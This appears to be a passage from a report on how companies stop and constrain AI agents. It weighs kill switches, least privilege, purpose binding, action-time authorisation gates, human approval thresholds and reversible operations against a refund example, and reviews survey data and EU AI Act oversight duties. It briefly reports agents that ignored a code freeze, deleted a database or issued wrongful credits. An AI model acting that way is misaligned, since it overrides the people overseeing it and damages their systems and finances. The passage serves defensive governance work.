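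Respondents also showed little demand for a special product to stop agents. When asked what would most help them use more agents safely, 24% chose an immediate kill switch or revocation control, while 52% chose real-time visibility into what agents do and 45% chose a clear separation between the identities of agents and people. Aembit, which sells identity controls, helped write the questionnaire. This may have favoured the answer about separate identities, but Aembit has no obvious reason to play down revocation.

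Some products already provide part of what companies need to stop an agent. Forkast News describes Universal Logout, a function from the identity company Okta, as a working kill switch for agents that became generally available on 30 April 2026. It adds that the function is only one component of a wider strategy.

When an agent has its own account, runs on the company's own server and makes changes slowly enough for someone to notice, an administrator can disable the account and end the process within minutes. A dedicated product for stopping such an agent would add little apart from convenience.

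The ordinary tools for stopping an agent work less well when its account also runs the customer chat, when a supplier controls the processes, or when work is already waiting in another system's queue. They are also too slow for an agent that can delete a database in seconds. Only 29% of Baron's respondents were very confident that they could revoke an agent's access quickly, and the survey did not ask them to demonstrate it, so their confidence is a poor guide to how they would cope in these cases. About 18% reported using no agents, so some answers may describe what an organisation expects to do rather than what it has done.

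Buying a dedicated kill switch would not solve all of these problems either. In the case of the $20 credits, the company's staff would still have stopped the wrong agent, even with the best product on the market. They needed to know that the second agent existed, who was responsible for it and which account only it used.

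## Controls that limit harm before a stop, and what the law requires

Staff usually stop an agent only after it has done something wrong, however quickly they can act. Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026) describes agents that change records, create accounts and release code through requests that finish before anyone reviews them. A control that blocks a harmful request before it runs does not depend on anyone reacting in time.

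### How five controls treat the same refund

A customer writes that her $60 order arrived late and asks for her money back. Company policy is to refund the $5 delivery fee, but the agent tries to refund the whole order.

Under least privilege, an administrator limits in advance what the agent's account can do. The refund agent might be able to read orders and create refunds, but not open bank details or delete orders. These limits rule out some kinds of harm, including a deletion like the one at PocketOS. They do not prevent the $60 refund, because an agent that handles refunds needs permission to make them. The main drawback is that the agent is less useful. If the customer also asks about a double charge on her card, the agent cannot look it up, and she has to wait for a person.

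Purpose binding ties the permission to the task. When the helpdesk records the complaint as a late delivery, the company's software gives the agent a permission that covers one order and one delivery fee. The payment system then rejects the $60 refund because the permission is limited to $5. This works only if the helpdesk labels the complaint correctly. If it had recorded a lost parcel, for which customers get a full refund, the agent would have received permission to pay all $60. Someone also has to define each purpose and its limits, and a complaint about both a late parcel and a broken cup doesn't fit neatly into either purpose.

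With authorisation at the moment of action, software checks each request against current conditions just before carrying it out. Built In's *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?* describes a gate that compares every proposed action with an explicit list of permitted operations, then allows or refuses it. A gate for refunds could also check whether the complaint is still open and whether the customer has already received the money, which would stop an agent from repeating a refund after a restart.

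Built In prefers such a gate to filters that estimate whether an action is dangerous, because those can miss an action that looks legitimate but does harm in context. But a simple list of permitted actions has the same weakness. If it permits refunds without setting a maximum, the $60 refund goes through. It would also let through a refund the company doesn't owe if the courier's data wrongly showed a parcel as late. At 50 milliseconds per check, the gate would add only a second to a task with 20 actions. An outage would be a bigger problem, because the company would have to either halt all refunds or let them through unchecked.

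Human approval is practical only for some actions. Amit Verma of the software company Neuron7.ai suggests that an agent could carry out some actions directly, need confirmation for others, and have no access to the rest (Das and Aryan, 2026, *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*). The company might require a manager's approval for refunds above $20. The manager would then see the $60 request and could reject it. If the agent makes 400 refunds a day and 20 are above the limit, checking those 20 at a minute each takes 20 minutes, while checking all 400 would take nearly seven hours.

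A limit of this kind does not catch small mistakes, even when there are many of them. The agent that wrongly gave 300 customers a $20 credit would never have exceeded it, so the manager would have seen none of those credits. People may also approve requests without much thought if nearly every request they see is correct. Customers owed a large refund may have to wait until Monday for a manager to approve it.

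Reversible operations limit the damage from mistakes that get past the other controls. The payment system could hold each refund for 24 hours before sending the money, so that staff have time to find and cancel mistaken ones. The hold would also delay every correct refund by a day. Staff can restore deleted records from independent backups. If the agent has shown one customer's debts to another, though, a backup cannot undo the disclosure.

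Refusing the $60 refund prevents the overpayment, but the customer is still owed $5. Steering, which Check Point prefers to a kill switch in such cases, could block the $60 refund and propose one for $5 instead. According to ETN, Check Point's method checks each planned action against the agent's original task.

Check Point, a vendor, says its own research found that steering prevents attacks about as well as refusal, but ETN gives no figures for this. The finding is also about attacks, whereas Check Point recommends steering mainly for agents that go too far without an attacker. An agent that overpays customers because it misunderstood a policy may respond to steering differently from one following an attacker's instructions.

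### How many companies use these controls

In EMA's survey for Cequence, 34.2% of respondents said their organisation checks whether an agent is authorised at the moment it acts, and 32.7% said it gives agents least-privilege access, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is 69 and 66 of the 202 respondents, so the difference means little. The sample also included companies that were still evaluating agents.

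Yet 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, so at least 61% (94 − 32.7) had this confidence without reporting least privilege. "Somewhat" confident is a low bar, and some of these companies may have narrowed their agents' access without meeting a strict definition. Cequence Security goes further and describes the two-thirds that did not report least privilege as running on "broad standing permissions". Cequence benefits from this reading because it sells software that checks authorisation at the moment an agent acts.

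Companies also have to maintain their lists of permitted actions and connections. According to the announcement in Global Security Mag, 14% of organisations let agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol without restriction. Most others used an approved list, but only 49% of those with a list had a dedicated team that regularly maintained and audited it. An outdated list can permit a tool the company no longer trusts or block one the agent needs.

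Illumio asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. Only a quarter chose explicit limits on what an agent may do, the least popular answer, according to Help Net Security. The rest may also have such limits, since each respondent could name only two controls. But the answers suggest that many companies trust guardrails more, meaning the instructions and constraints built into the AI itself. Guardrails ranked near the top, along with outside containment and human oversight. A guardrail that consists of an instruction works only if the model follows it, and Replit's agent did not follow the code freeze.

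In the same survey, 70% of respondents also said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent investigate a security problem or change a live system without anyone checking its work.

Das and Aryan report more caution in a survey of 500 large companies by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks, and just 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Both surveys could be right, because a small refund is a simple task that may once have needed a supervisor's signature. Giving agents only simple work is a way to limit harm, but it also limits what companies gain from them.

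Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara advises companies to start with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would harm them most, write down the three or four things it needs to do, and limit it to those. This is sensible because it does not require a complete list of agents, which many companies lack. However, it does not restrict an unknown agent with the same access.

### Whether better-prepared companies have fewer incidents

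The most striking evidence that governance prevents harm comes from Kiteworks' 2026 survey, which reports that 34% of organisations in its highest maturity tier had AI incidents, compared with 91% in its lowest. If the controls caused all of this difference, they would prevent all incidents at more than half of the organisations in the lowest tier. But the difference has several other possible explanations.

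Kiteworks scores each organisation on general data security and on AI governance, then multiplies the two scores to produce an overall index. The scores averaged 39 and 35 out of 100, and the index averaged 16.2. If the two scores were unrelated and Kiteworks simply multiplied them and divided by 100, the index would average about 13.7. The higher actual figure suggests that organisations with strong AI governance also tended to have strong general security. Security measures that have little to do with AI, such as careful account management, may therefore partly explain the low incident rate in the top tier.

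Company size could explain even more of the gap. Kiteworks found that global enterprises were the least likely of any size of organisation to reach the top tier, and it concludes that large budgets do not make organisations mature. Large enterprises probably also run more agents. Suppose, as before, that each agent has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year. About 34% of companies with 41 agents would have at least one incident, compared with about 91% of companies with 240 agents. Differences in the number of agents could therefore produce Kiteworks' result even if every company had the same controls. Region could matter as well, since only North American organisations reached the top tier in meaningful numbers.

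Differences in detection probably have the opposite effect. A company with good logs will discover incidents that another company would miss, which should raise the reported rate in the top tier, so the true gap could be larger than the reported one. However, respondents may have counted different things. Kiteworks does not define an AI incident in the post that reports the comparison, so one organisation might count an employee who used an unapproved chatbot while another counts only confirmed leaks. Someone who has just dealt with a bad incident may also rate their company's controls more harshly.

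The post also omits the number of organisations in each tier. If the top tier had only 30, its 34% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Even then, chance alone would be unlikely to explain a 57-point gap.

Kiteworks built the score and could choose which answers counted and where each tier began, both of which affect the size of the gap. It also sells products for several of the controls it recommends, including centralised logging. It calls the difference "a fork in the road" rather than a gradual slope, but testing that claim requires the rates for the middle tiers as well as those for the top and bottom.

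It is reasonable to believe that better-governed companies have fewer incidents, because their controls could plausibly prevent them. But the figures do not show how much any one control would help. A comparison of companies with similar numbers of agents would be more useful, especially if it recorded incidents before and after the companies introduced purpose binding or checks at the moment an agent acts.

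### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems to be stoppable only if it classifies them as high-risk. This duty falls mainly on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system (or has it developed) and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds an agent for its own use can therefore be its provider.

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to intervene or to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no time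 limit for the halt.

Article 14 doesn't mention credentials or queued requests. For an agent that makes payments, a safe state should arguably mean that no waiting payment goes out after the stop and no customer gets paid twice. A provider may be unable to ensure this alone, because the company using the agent controls its access to the payment system. The article allows for this by letting the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for that company to carry out, or both.

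The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and, in most cases, keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

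"Risk" here means a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An agent that rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity could therefore trigger the duty to suspend, but one that overpays refunds probably would not, because the harm is to the company's finances.

Neither duty applied in 2025, and neither applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk uses. The new dates are:

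- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain uses in recruitment and credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The duties will not apply to a high-risk system that a provider puts on the market or into service before the relevant date, unless its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore introduce a recruitment agent in November 2027 and use it for years without coming under either article, if its design stays much the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

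### Whether an ordinary office agent needs a stop

The AI Act will usually not require an agent that drafts replies, pays refunds or updates orders to have a stop, even after December 2027. The Act does not treat agents as a separate category. Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* reports the Commission's view that the existing definitions cover them, so an agent's classification depends on what it is for.

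According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), Annex III contains an exhaustive list of high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. The list does not include refunding a delivery fee, but it covers ranking job applicants. The Commission's *Employment* gives automated job matching and ranking as an example.

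An agent can become high-risk if its purpose changes. The customer-reply agent can read payment histories without falling under Annex III, but a version intended to judge individual customers' creditworthiness would normally fall under it. Requiring an employee to approve each judgement would not by itself avoid the classification. Dividing the work among several agents would not avoid it either, because the draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people.

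The main uncertainty is whether general-purpose assistants count as high-risk. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the guidelines as making a system high-risk if its documentation does not consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses. It warns that this could bring both providers and users of general-purpose agents under the rules. On this reading, an assistant advertised for "any office task" could need a stop under Article 14, even if a customer only uses it to summarise meetings. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* notes that the guidelines are not law, though authorities will use them as a starting point, and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Suppliers can reduce the uncertainty by stating clearly which uses they exclude.

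Other laws still apply to agents outside the AI Act's high-risk category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several that can apply, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the NIS2 Directive on cyber security. The GDPR requires companies to protect personal data with appropriate security, so a company whose agent leaks customer records may break the law even though no rule required a stop button. In financial services, Nandakumara says regulators in the UK and Australia expect companies to name a person accountable for the results of AI. That person can speed up the decision to stop an agent, but may still lack the technical means to stop it.

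Voluntary guidance covers more agents than Article 14 does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework applies to AI systems of any kind. It calls for organisations to be able to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and to make clear who is responsible for doing so. The refund agent's overpayments are such results, although they threaten nobody's health or rights. The 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, which recommends that people be able to interrupt an agent mid-task, is also broad enough to cover ordinary office agents. Neither document penalises companies that ignore it, but a customer could make the measures binding by writing them into a contract.
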